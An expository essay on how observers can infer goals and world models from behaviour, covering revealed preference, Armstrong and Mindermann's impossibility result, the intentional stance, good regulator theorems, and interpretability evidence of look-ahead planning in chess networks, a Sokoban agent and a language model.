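An observer can explain any behaviour, including Jones's costly lawsuit over his briefcase, as the pursuit of some goal. Whenever someone acts against a supposed goal, the observer can add another goal that the act serves. Unless there is some limit on adding goals, every possible behaviour counts as a success.

### A utility function for anything

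Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, a 2018 forum post about whether advanced AI must pursue goals, gave a recipe that works for any agent. Let h be the history of everything that has happened so far and a an action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Any agent maximises a utility function that gives 1 at every step to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, because no other behaviour could earn more. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to twitching and 0 to everything else.

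This function can't be used to predict what the robot will do, because nobody can write it down without already knowing that. Saying that the robot acts as if it had a goal therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour. Looking at past behaviour doesn't help either. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that, whatever an agent has done, some utility function ranks it above everything else the agent could have done.

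The claim becomes informative again if the observer limits what utility can depend on. Suppose a trader would pay a penny for each of three swaps: an apple for a cherry, a cherry for a banana, and a banana for an apple. If she starts with an apple and makes all three, she ends up with an apple and three pennies less. No utility function fits these choices if her utility depends only on the fruit and money she holds and she prefers more money to less. If it can depend on the whole history, a utility function that values swapping itself could explain them.

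Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied to Shah that pressure to be consistent still moves agents towards pursuing goals, even if consistency alone does not require it. The strength of this reply depends on what counts as a loss. The trader has a reason to change because she wants to keep her pennies, but the robot loses nothing by twitching unless something outside it, such as natural selection, favours other results.

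### What purchases reveal

Economists limit the possible goals by assuming that buyers prefer more goods to fewer. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to work out a buyer's ranking of goods from what she buys at different prices. He wanted a theory "freed from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Spurrett 2018, *The Descent of Preferences*). Economists kept the word "utility" but generally used it without claiming anything about what happens in the buyer's head.

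If a buyer chooses one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes it at least as much. If the other bundle was cheaper, she must like her choice more, because she could have bought the cheaper bundle and had money left for extra goods. Suppose she buys bread and cheese, and write (2, 4) for two units of bread and four of cheese. The costs are:

| Prices of bread and cheese | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) |
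|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 10 | 8 |
| (2, 1) | 8 | 10 |

Suppose a shopper buys two goods. At prices (1, 2) she buys the bundle (2, 4), and at prices (2, 1) she buys (4, 2). Each time the other bundle would have cost less, so she must prefer (2, 4) in the first case and (4, 2) in the second. No utility function that increases with the amount of goods can fit both choices. If she had bought (4, 2) at the first prices and (2, 4) at the second, she would have spent 8 each time and could not have afforded the other bundle. Those choices are consistent, and she may just be buying more of whichever good is cheaper.

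The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this test to chains of purchases. If a chain shows that she likes x at least as much as y, she must never buy y when x would have cost less. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases passes a test of this kind exactly when some utility function that increases with the amount of goods fits all of them. Hal Varian gave the axiom its present form in 1982. Without the assumption that more is better, any set would pass, because a buyer who was indifferent between all goods could have bought anything.

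Afriat also proposed a way to measure how serious a violation is. In the example, the contradiction disappears if the test treats each budget as 8 instead of 10, so the buyer's choices are 80 per cent efficient.

Passing the test may be only weak evidence of a goal, because random choices usually pass too. Suppose one of Becker's random buyers has 10 to spend and is equally likely to choose any point on each budget line. She contradicts herself only if she buys less than 3⅓ units of the cheaper good both times. Since she could buy up to 10 units, the probability of this is one third each time, so she fails the test one time in nine. Using many budgets that cross one another makes the test harder to pass by chance. Researchers have applied consistency tests to animals, people and, more recently, language models.

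Even a hard test would not show how the buyer chooses. For Spurrett, having preferences means representing the value of outcomes or actions, not just behaving consistently. He suggests that an animal could have detailed preferences about food but switch between foraging and other activities without comparing their values. If an observer fitted one utility function to such an animal's whole day, the animal would represent only part of what the function described.

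### Separating goals from errors

Revealed preference assumes that people choose what they like best, but people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could work out a person's goals and errors together. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her policy is then

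π = p(R)

The observer knows π and has to find p and R. Any reward function at all will fit, because some planner turns it into the observed behaviour. Suppose a woman always takes cake when she could have fruit. Three of the possible explanations are:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what she does | She always picks the action with the highest reward |
| Not to do what she does | She always picks the action with the lowest reward |
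| Nothing | She follows a fixed routine whatever the reward |

Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, so more observation does not help to identify the agent's goal.

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to rule out the three in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can be used to generate the policy, so their description can't be much shorter than the policy's own. The three explanations add only a few lines to a description of the policy, so they are among the simplest available.

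A realistic explanation probably has to contain much more detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify the size of every such bias. We also cannot use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite, because it takes about as long to describe someone who wants R and pursues it fairly well as someone who wants the reverse of R and is equally bad at getting it, and the two behave in exactly the same way.

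The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, because a language designed for the purpose could make any explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex, which they support with examples but do not prove. But the problem of opposite goals does not depend on that conjecture.

### Assumptions that help

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A common assumption is that people make random errors but choose better options more often. In the usual model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β · value), where β is positive and measures how reliably the person chooses better options.

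Suppose the woman takes cake three times out of four, and let Δ be how much more she values cake than fruit. Then e^(βΔ) = 3, so βΔ is about 1.1. Because β is positive, she must prefer cake. The observer still can't tell whether she has a strong preference and chooses carelessly or a weak one and chooses carefully. But if her choices between sums of money show that β is 0.55 per euro, and she is equally careful about food, then cake is worth €2 more to her than fruit.

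This method fails when errors are systematic. A dieter who gives in to cake every evening will look like someone who wants cake. Owain Evans and colleagues have therefore modelled specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, while inferring people's preferences. Asking people what they want may also help, although the order of the questions can change their answers.

An agent's failures can be mistaken for its goals. *Goal-directedness*, a post on explaining behaviour by goals, gives the example of a wasp that flies into a sugar-water trap. The wasp's behaviour fits the goal of being trapped better than the goal of getting sugar. Similarly, a weak chess player who loses most games may look as if he is trying to lose. The post recommends including the agent's limits in the explanation, such as how far ahead the chess player can search or what the wasp can know about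 the trap.

Suppose an animal can't tell sweet berries, which benefit it by 2 units, from poisonous ones, which harm it by 100. If more than one berry in 51 is poisonous, eating them does more harm than good on average, so an animal that avoids both kinds may still want nutritious food. But an observer who can freely invent limits on what the animal perceives can explain any behaviour, so a separate experiment should check whether the animal really can't tell the berries apart.

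### Agent or device?

People usually deal with this problem by assuming that others are mostly rational. Dennett called this the intentional stance. We predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. In the physical stance, we instead use the laws of physics and what the system is made of. The design stance is between the two and relies on what a thing's parts are for. The ants' removal of corpses is easy to predict from the design stance.

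For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in enough detail. The stance supplies the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann ask for, but does not show when that assumption is justified. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, takes a view similar to Dennett's. It argues that we can always model a system as a maximiser, so the question is whether doing so is a good idea.

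Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. A "device" explanation directly specifies how a system responds to its inputs. An "agent" explanation specifies a goal and works out the actions that would achieve it. If D is the probability of the observed actions under a mixture of device explanations, and G their probability under a mixture of agent explanations, then with equal prior odds

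P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature". AlphaGo, the program that learned to play the board game Go, includes a neural network that plays well by reacting only to the current position, without searching ahead. Describing this network as a device requires a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

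Orseau and his co-authors tested the method on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device explanations, each move depended on the previous move and on what was in front of the triangle. In the agent explanations, the triangle headed for one of the balloons by the shortest route but sometimes made mistakes. The odds below follow from their results.

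| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient route gave stronger evidence of agency than the direct one because it was longer and harder for a simple device to produce. Neither explanation predicted the random moves as well as guessing each of the four directions with equal probability would have.

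The result also depends on which explanations the observer allows. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the device explanation did better than the explanation that it was an agent with one fixed goal, but much worse than the explanation that it was an agent that could switch goals. When the triangle turned at each wall, the device explanation won, but avoiding walls was not among the four goals considered. Orseau and colleagues describe agency as relative to the observer's knowledge and assumptions.

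### Changing what an action does

An experimenter can intervene as well as observe. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Discovering Agents* that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

A rat that always turns left at a junction and finds food there may be seeking food, or it may just have a habit of turning left. To find out, an experimenter can move the food to the right and give the rat time to discover the change. If the rat keeps turning left indefinitely, food was not its goal. If it switches to the right, its behaviour depends on where turning leads.

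Perhaps a bell rings whenever the rat reaches the food, and the rat likes the bell. The experimenter can then make a right turn bring only food and a left turn only ring the bell. A rat that wants food will go right. If it keeps going left after learning that the bell no longer brings food, it values the bell for its own sake.

The hypothesis that the rat seeks food makes a prediction that could turn out wrong, unlike Shah's utility function, which the observer fills in only after seeing which way the rat turns. The criterion therefore avoids the emptiness problem, but it requires evidence of what happens when the experimenter changes the effects of actions, which a recording of the rat's left turns would not provide.

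A thermostat fails this test. If someone reverses the wiring so that switching on the heater cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on as the room gets colder. An engineer would soon notice and reverse the thermostat's rule, so the engineer and thermostat together pass. Similarly, if removing corpses from the nest began to harm an ant colony, each ant would keep doing it, but over many generations selection would favour ants that left the corpses alone. In second-order rationality, the process that shaped the behaviour may be the only part that responds to a change in what actions achieve. Whether a system passes therefore depends on whether the experimenter counts that process as part of the system and gives it enough time to respond.

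Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the yes-or-no question into a matter of degree. They measure how much better an observer can predict behaviour by assuming that the agent pursues a given goal, with some errors, than by guessing all options equally. For a single choice among n options, the score is the highest value, over all β, of the average of

log₂ P(choice) − log₂(1/n)

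where P is again proportional to e^(β · expected utility).

Suppose food appears on the left or right at random and the rat can see it. A rat that always goes to the food scores 1 bit, and one that does so 90 per cent of the time scores 0.53. A rat that always turns left scores 0, because knowing where the food is does not help to predict its choice. But if the food had always been on the left, this rat would also have scored 1 bit, so the observer must see it in varied situations. The observer must also limit the candidate goals, since Shah's function would give a full score to any rat that behaved predictably.

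### Groups with goals of their own

An ant colony can choose a nest more consistently than its ants, which suggests that a group may have a goal that explains its behaviour better than its members' goals do. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives conditions for treating a group as one agent. Anything maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same value (the emptiness problem), so the paper requires a "non-trivial" agent to behave differently in at least two situations. This excludes systems that never respond to anything, but a constant utility function still fits systems that do respond, so the observer needs other reasons to prefer a particular goal.

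One example is a learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action the critic scores highest. Neither part aims at reward, but if the critic's predictions are accurate, the program picks the most rewarding action. If a different action starts to bring the most reward, the critic's predictions change and so does the actor's choice. Kenton and colleagues had suggested treating the pair as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues justify this by proving that a simpler model, with one agent that maximises reward, gives the same results as the detailed model when an experimenter changes how the parts work.

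Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. Each citizen's utility depended on their own country's pollution and the world total. The researchers then changed how much citizens benefited from pollution and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. They compared the errors of these predictions with the errors from assuming that pollution would stay the same.

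| Voting method | Error if each country is one agent | Error if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves method picks the level with the highest total utility and charges voters for the losses they impose on others. Treating the country as one agent unsurprisingly works well here, because the sum of the citizens' utility functions has exactly the same form as the individual functions. The median vote is a better test because it doesn't add up utilities, and the one-agent model still removed 89 per cent of the error. When a citizen picked at random decides for everyone, there is little reason to expect stable national preferences, and the model did worse than assuming no change. The simulation shows that voting rules can make a group more or less like an agent, but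 it leaves out the parties, lobbies and governments of real countries.

### When several goals fit

An experiment can distinguish between two possible goals only if it offers one without the other. Artificial sweeteners make this possible for sweetness and energy. Spurrett notes that they trigger sensors whose proper function is to respond to digestible sugars. If an animal keeps drinking a sweetened liquid that contains no energy, sweetness predicts its behaviour better than energy does. The taste for sweetness spread because sweet food gave the animal's ancestors energy, which raised their fitness, though sweetness alone did not benefit them.

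Both answers can therefore be right. We should treat the animal as seeking sweetness if we want to predict its next drink, but treat energy as the latent goal if we want to know why it likes sweet things, because a latent goal has to explain the form of the behaviour.

A system's history can also leave its goal unsettled. Dennett imagined a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. Its owners move it to Panama, where it also accepts a local coin, the quarter-balboa, which it cannot distinguish from a quarter. In the United States, accepting a quarter-balboa would have been a mistake. If the Panamanian owners chose the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, accepting an American quarter is now the mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. For Dennett, what the machine detects depends on what people use it for, and during the move there may be no right answer about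 what it detects. He thought the same was true of organisms, with natural selection in place of the owners.

If two goals always coincided while selection or learning shaped a behaviour, that history gives no reason to prefer either. An observer can choose the shorter description, or wait for new circumstances to separate the goals and see which predicts better. Sometimes there is no need to choose. *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (tsvibt, 2022) gives the example of a soap bubble, which can be described as wanting a small surface or as obeying the laws of pressure and surface tension. Both descriptions are useful, although the first needs more qualification.

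People can also interpret themselves. tsvibt suggests that they look back at what they have done, ask what goal would explain it, and then adopt that goal. This could explain why people who have agreed to display a small sign are later much more willing to put a big, ugly one with a similar message in their front yard. But doing something for a cause sometimes makes people feel free to act against it. tsvibt admits that the idea leaves open how people choose among the goals that fit. For example, infants pay special attention to snakes, and they could later interpret this attention as a sign that snakes are dangerous or that snakes are good to eat. If the suggestion is right, several goals may fit a person's past equally well until she adopts one, which then becomes a represented goal and influences what she does next.

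## Must a capable agent model its world and plan?

A person who has adopted a goal can choose actions by predicting where each would lead, which takes a world model, or by following rules that need no predictions, as the fielder does. Rules work well for a narrow task such as catching a ball, but an agent that has to succeed at many different tasks may need a world model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that even such an agent can do without an internal model, because the world is its own best model and a robot can look at it whenever it needs to.

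### The lookup table

In principle, an agent could do anything a planner does without predicting anything. A table could list what the planner does in every possible situation, and an agent that only looked up its situation in the table would behave exactly as the planner would. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that held conversations this way, and used it to argue that intelligent behaviour does not prove intelligence.

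Nobody could build such a table for a rich task such as chess, which has over 10⁴⁴ legal positions. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had the chess program Stockfish rate every legal move in about 530 million positions from 10 million human games. Stockfish spent about 1.5 seconds on each position, or more than 24 years in total on a single machine. At that speed, 10⁴⁴ positions would take over 10⁴⁴ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Even the 530 million positions included only 14.7 per cent of those in 1,000 games from the following month, mostly from the opening moves.

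In chess the agent always wants to win. An agent that takes instructions also needs entries for every goal, and goals multiply much faster than situations. Suppose the world has S states and the agent has A actions. A subgoal is a set of state-action pairs, any one of which will do, so there are 2^(S · A) possible subgoals and 2^(n · S · A) sequences of n subgoals. If an instruction can also offer a choice between sequences, the number of goals grows roughly as

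2^(2^(n · S · A))

which is the growth rate that Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives. Take a world that consists of one light switch, which is on or off and which the agent can flip or leave alone. There are then about 65,000 goals with one subgoal, 10⁷⁷ with two and 10¹²³³ with three. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

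A real agent must therefore use regularities that many situations share, so that it needs far less information than the table would hold. A world model does this, since a page of rules about how the pieces move generates every position in chess. But a rule of thumb does it too, and the fielder uses the same one for countless different flights of the ball. So the size of the table doesn't prove that a capable agent needs a model.

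### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby seemed to supply the missing proof in 1970, in a paper called *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady. Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot, and a climate-control unit responds by heating, switching off or cooling, so that the room is always at 20 degrees. Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcome,

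H(Z) = −Σ p(z) · log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as it becomes less predictable.

Conant and Ashby proved that if a regulator achieves the lowest possible entropy and is no more complicated than it has to be, it takes one definite action in each state of the system. The weather then determines the unit's settings, and they called this correspondence a model of the weather. They concluded that the only worthwhile way to design a regulator was to build a model first.

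The theorem proves much less than its title claims. It covers only the simplest of the best regulators. If switching off and running a fan work equally well in mild weather, a unit that chooses between them at random keeps the room just as steady, but the theorem does not apply to it. The "model" may also carry no information about the system. In a deep cellar that stays at 12 degrees whatever the weather, the simplest good regulator is a unit that is always off. Its setting is still a function of the weather, because each kind of weather goes with one setting, but that setting is always the same. Low entropy also does not guarantee success, because a room that is always freezing has an entropy of zero.

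The theorem also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly (*Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers*, 2026). Such a regulator does not have to predict anything, although people usually want a model so that they can make predictions.

### Reading beliefs into a thermostat

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version that does cover every good regulator, including those that see only part of their surroundings. To do this, they changed what "having a model" means. In their theorem, an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them sensibly.

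Suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 18 and 22 degrees. The room warms by one degree a minute with the heater on and cools by one degree a minute with it off. The sensor registers only whether the room is at 19 or below, at 21 or above, or in between. The thermostat turns the heater on in the first case, turns it off in the second, and otherwise leaves it as it is. If the room starts at 19 with the heater on, it warms to 21, cools to 19, and repeats this cycle forever.

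The observer lists the combinations of heater state and temperature that occur in this cycle. The thermostat's "belief" is the set of temperatures listed with its present state: 19 or 20 when the heater is on, and 20 or 21 when it is off. These beliefs change much as a person's would. Someone who knows that the room is at 19 or 20 and heats it for a minute can infer that it is now at 20 or 21. If the sensor then registers 21 or above, the temperature must be 21. The thermostat now turns the heater off, and its "belief" becomes 20 or 21. This includes the true temperature but is less precise than it could be, which Virgo and colleagues allow because a reasoner may forget details she does not need.

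Such beliefs depend partly on the observer, who decides what counts as the agent, what its goal is and which starting points to consider. An observer who also considers the room starting at 18 with the heater on will attribute a slightly different belief to the same thermostat. Virgo and colleagues connect their approach with Dennett's intentional stance and accept that some of the resulting models are trivial. A doorstop is a good regulator of a door, so by the theorem it has a belief too, but it has only one state and its belief never changes. At the other extreme, a detective's inner state changes with each piece of evidence as she rules out suspects.

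Brooks could accept that his robots have models in this sense, since doorstops also have them, so the theorem can't settle the dispute with him.

### Agents that cope with change

A more informative theorem has to assume that the agent can do more than keep one thing steady. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent that makes a single decision and must still make it well when conditions change. Suppose the agent guesses whether the lawn is wet. A wet lawn leads to muddy footprints in the hall, so footprints are usually a good clue. After someone has mopped the hall, a clean floor is no longer a sign of a dry lawn. To guess well in both cases, the agent needs the information that the lawn affects the floor and that the floor does not affect the lawn.

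In the theorem, the agent is told what has changed but cannot practise under the new conditions. If it always chooses optimally, an observer can work out from its choices alone which variables influence which, and how strongly, among those that affect its success. If it falls slightly short of the optimum, the observer's errors are roughly proportional to the shortfall.

The method is to find the point at which the agent changes its answer. Suppose a sprinkler, when on, wets the lawn with a probability p that the observer doesn't know, and the agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether the lawn is wet or dry. The observer tells the agent that someone will turn the sprinkler on with probability q and otherwise cover the lawn to keep it dry. The lawn will then be wet with probability q · p, so the best guess changes from "dry" to "wet" when q · p passes one half. If the agent switches at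 q = 0.625, the observer can infer that p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8 without watching the sprinkler.

The agent has to cope with changes to every relevant variable, which is a demanding requirement. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes would reveal a less complete model. They also assume that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its success. This assumption suits a forecaster or a doctor making a diagnosis, but excludes a robot that changes its surroundings.

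### Agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, covered agents that act over many steps. Here the environment stays the same and the goals vary. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The chances of moving from one state to another depend only on the present state and action, and do not change over time.
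- The agent sees the state of the environment, has at least two actions and does not choose at random.
- A goal is a sequence of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth.

The agent need not be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ is its maximum failure rate compared with an ideal agent. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Then an observer who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can estimate P with an error of at most

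√(2 · P · (1 − P) / ((n − 1) · (1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, the bound works out as follows:

| Depth of goals | Success compared with an ideal agent | Largest error in P |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | At least 90% | 0.25 |
| 100 | At least 90% | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | At least 90% | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | At least 10% | 0.07 |

An agent that does only a tenth as well as an ideal one can still reveal an accurate model if its goals are long enough. However, the agent may know almost nothing about rare events. An error of 0.01 hardly matters when P is 0.5, but it is ten times the true value when P is 0.001.

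The observer extracts the estimate by offering the agent an either-or goal. Suppose a robot has a door that opens with unknown probability P each time the robot pushes it. The robot succeeds if it raises its left arm and the door opens at most r times in ten pushes, or if it raises its right arm and the door opens more than r times. A good agent raises the arm that matches the more likely result. If P is 0.7, the chance of at most six openings is 35 per cent and the chance of at most seven is 62 per cent, so the robot raises its right arm when r is 6 and its left when r is 7. An observer who sees this switch can infer that P is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, the range would be about 0.01 wide. If the robot sometimes chooses the less likely result, the switch is harder to locate and the range is wider.

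### Who is exempt

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent with only immediate goals need not have a model. Suppose an agent wants a light to come on at once and can pull one of two levers. If it pulls the left lever, the observer learns only that the left lever works at least as often as the right one. The left lever might work 90 per cent of the time or 1 per cent. Even perfect performance on such tasks reveals nothing definite about any of the probabilities.

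Agents with a single goal also fall outside the theorem, even if the goal takes many steps. This includes most cases in which selection or simple learning shaped the behaviour, such as a bacterium swimming towards food. Their behaviour still carries some information about the world. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) points out that any given policy is optimal in only a small share of possible environments, so an observer who learns that it is optimal can rule out the others. But with 20 states and five actions, there are 5²⁰ policies that assign one action to each state, so knowing which one is best supplies at most 46 bits. That is less than half a bit for each of the 100 combinations of state and action, and each combination has up to 20 probabilities for the next state. A specialist can therefore do its job perfectly while its behaviour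 reveals very little about how its world works.

Real agents may also do well at some long tasks and fail at others. Richens and colleagues tested this in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for them. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

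Cifuentes later extended the theorem to agents that choose at random or see only part of their surroundings, as long as δ is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the two halves of an either-or goal does at least half as well as an ideal agent, so when δ is above one half, its choices need not reveal anything. He also found an optimal agent that can wander at random after its first choice, because the goals have no deadline and it will eventually end up in the right place often enough. All its knowledge of the world shows in that first choice. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if the agent had to be quick.

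*World Models in Pieces* (2026) studies agents that are competent only in some situations. If a robot never crosses a certain bridge, an observer who assumes it is competent will conclude that the bridge is dangerous, but the robot may be wrong about the bridge. The paper proves that where an agent is not reliably competent, a false model of the world can make its behaviour look competent, so an observer cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether the recovered model is true. Its guarantees therefore cover only the parts of a model that concern steps at which the agent is close to optimal, which are often bottlenecks that many tasks pass through.

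### A model that the agent never consults

Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that an observer can recover a model from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues state that it does not show how, or whether, the agent uses the model to plan. A sailor might follow a printed list of the times when her boat can leave the harbour. A stranger could work out the tides from the list, but the sailor doesn't have to think about tides.

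The observer's method would also extract an accurate model from a lookup table of a planner's choices for all the goals in a very small environment, even though the table predicts nothing. The table's information about the world came from the planner. Similarly, natural selection or training can put information about the world into an agent's policy without giving the agent any ability to consider what would happen if it did something else.

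The theorem weakens the hope that model-free learning would avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works. An agent that learns from reward alone and becomes good at many long tasks must have picked up that information. Brooks could still be right that it never consults a model when it chooses. An experimenter can test this by changing what the agent knows and seeing whether its choices change at once, as devaluation tests do with rats. With an artificial neural network, the experimenter can also examine and alter its internal workings.

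### Chess without search

Chess programs traditionally choose a move by searching through possible continuations. Ruoss and colleagues used evaluations from one such program, Stockfish, to train a network that does no explicit search. It estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. The largest network had 270 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers.

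Its rating against other programs on Lichess was much lower, at 2299. The researchers also held a tournament between programs with and without search:

| Program | Explicit search? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, move-choosing network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move-choosing network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
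| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 0.05 seconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search still makes a large difference. By the usual rating formula, Leela's network on its own would score only about 4 per cent of the points against the full program. The best programs still search, including Stockfish and Leela, which *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists at 3652 and 3444 in April 2026, on a scale not comparable with Lichess ratings. Networks alone also remain strong. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a newer Leela network won all five of its games against a person rated above 2100.

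Ruoss and colleagues call their approach "amortized planning" because Stockfish searched in advance and the network learned to approximate the results. The network's moves are second-order rational in that the search that made them good took place outside the single choice. But even though the network runs no explicit search, it is still unclear what it does internally between receiving a position and rating a move.

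### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined Leela's move-choosing network, which was trained on games Leela played against itself. The network processes a position in 15 layers, each with a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. The researchers collected 22,500 puzzles that this network could solve and a weaker one could not. They asked whether the network represents the move a player will make after her opponent's reply to her next move.

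In their main method, the researchers made a small change to a chess puzzle, such as adding a pawn, that altered the best move. They ran the network on both versions, then ran it on the original again while replacing the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered version. If the network's choice changed, that square had been holding information that affected the choice.

The square where the player's later move would land was unusually important. Replacing the network's numbers for that square in one of the middle layers reduced its confidence in the right first move by the equivalent of a drop from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For the most influential square with no special role in the puzzle, the equivalent drop was from 50 to about 37 per cent.

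The researchers also found a connection that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first move. Cutting only this connection had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles, equivalent to a fall from 50 to 18 per cent or lower. Cutting the same component's other 4,095 connections all at once had much less effect. A simple program that read the network's internal numbers could identify the player's later move with 92 per cent accuracy in positions with a single best line of play.

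These interventions are better evidence of planning than playing strength is, because they show that the network's choice depends on its representation of a future move. They do not show that the network always chooses this way. Jenner and colleagues selected difficult puzzles. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply captures the piece that has just moved, and the results were weaker in the rest.

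*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and along more than one line of play, but that this depends heavily on the position. Even when the network's look-ahead reaches a correct solution, the network may not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network loses track of a correct solution, and attributed the failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead.

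### Plans for boxes and rhymes

Leela's network learned alongside a search program and may have picked up its look-ahead from that program. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent trained without search or a model. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

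The researchers first trained simple programs to predict the agent's future movements from its internal numbers, such as which way it would later push a box from a given square. They then watched these plans form while the agent processed a puzzle. Finally, they altered the numbers to represent a different plan, and the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. Its planning resembled a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. During training, the agent began to form such plans at the same stage as it began to play better when given extra time to compute.

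Bush and colleagues regard this as the first evidence from inside a network that model-free training can produce planning. The result concerns one type of network in a game where planning is unusually valuable, so other agents trained on reward may not learn to plan.

There is evidence that a language model can plan beyond the next word, even though it produces text one short piece at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, tested this with rhyming couplets. The researchers gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line that ended in "grab it". Using a method that breaks the model's internal activity down into recognisable concepts, they found that the concepts "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second. The model then wrote a line that ended in "rabbit".

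When the researchers suppressed the concept "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted the concept "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", even though "green" did not rhyme. The model had therefore chosen its last word early and fitted the rest of the line to it. This is planning over about half a dozen words, and is not evidence that the model plans further ahead.

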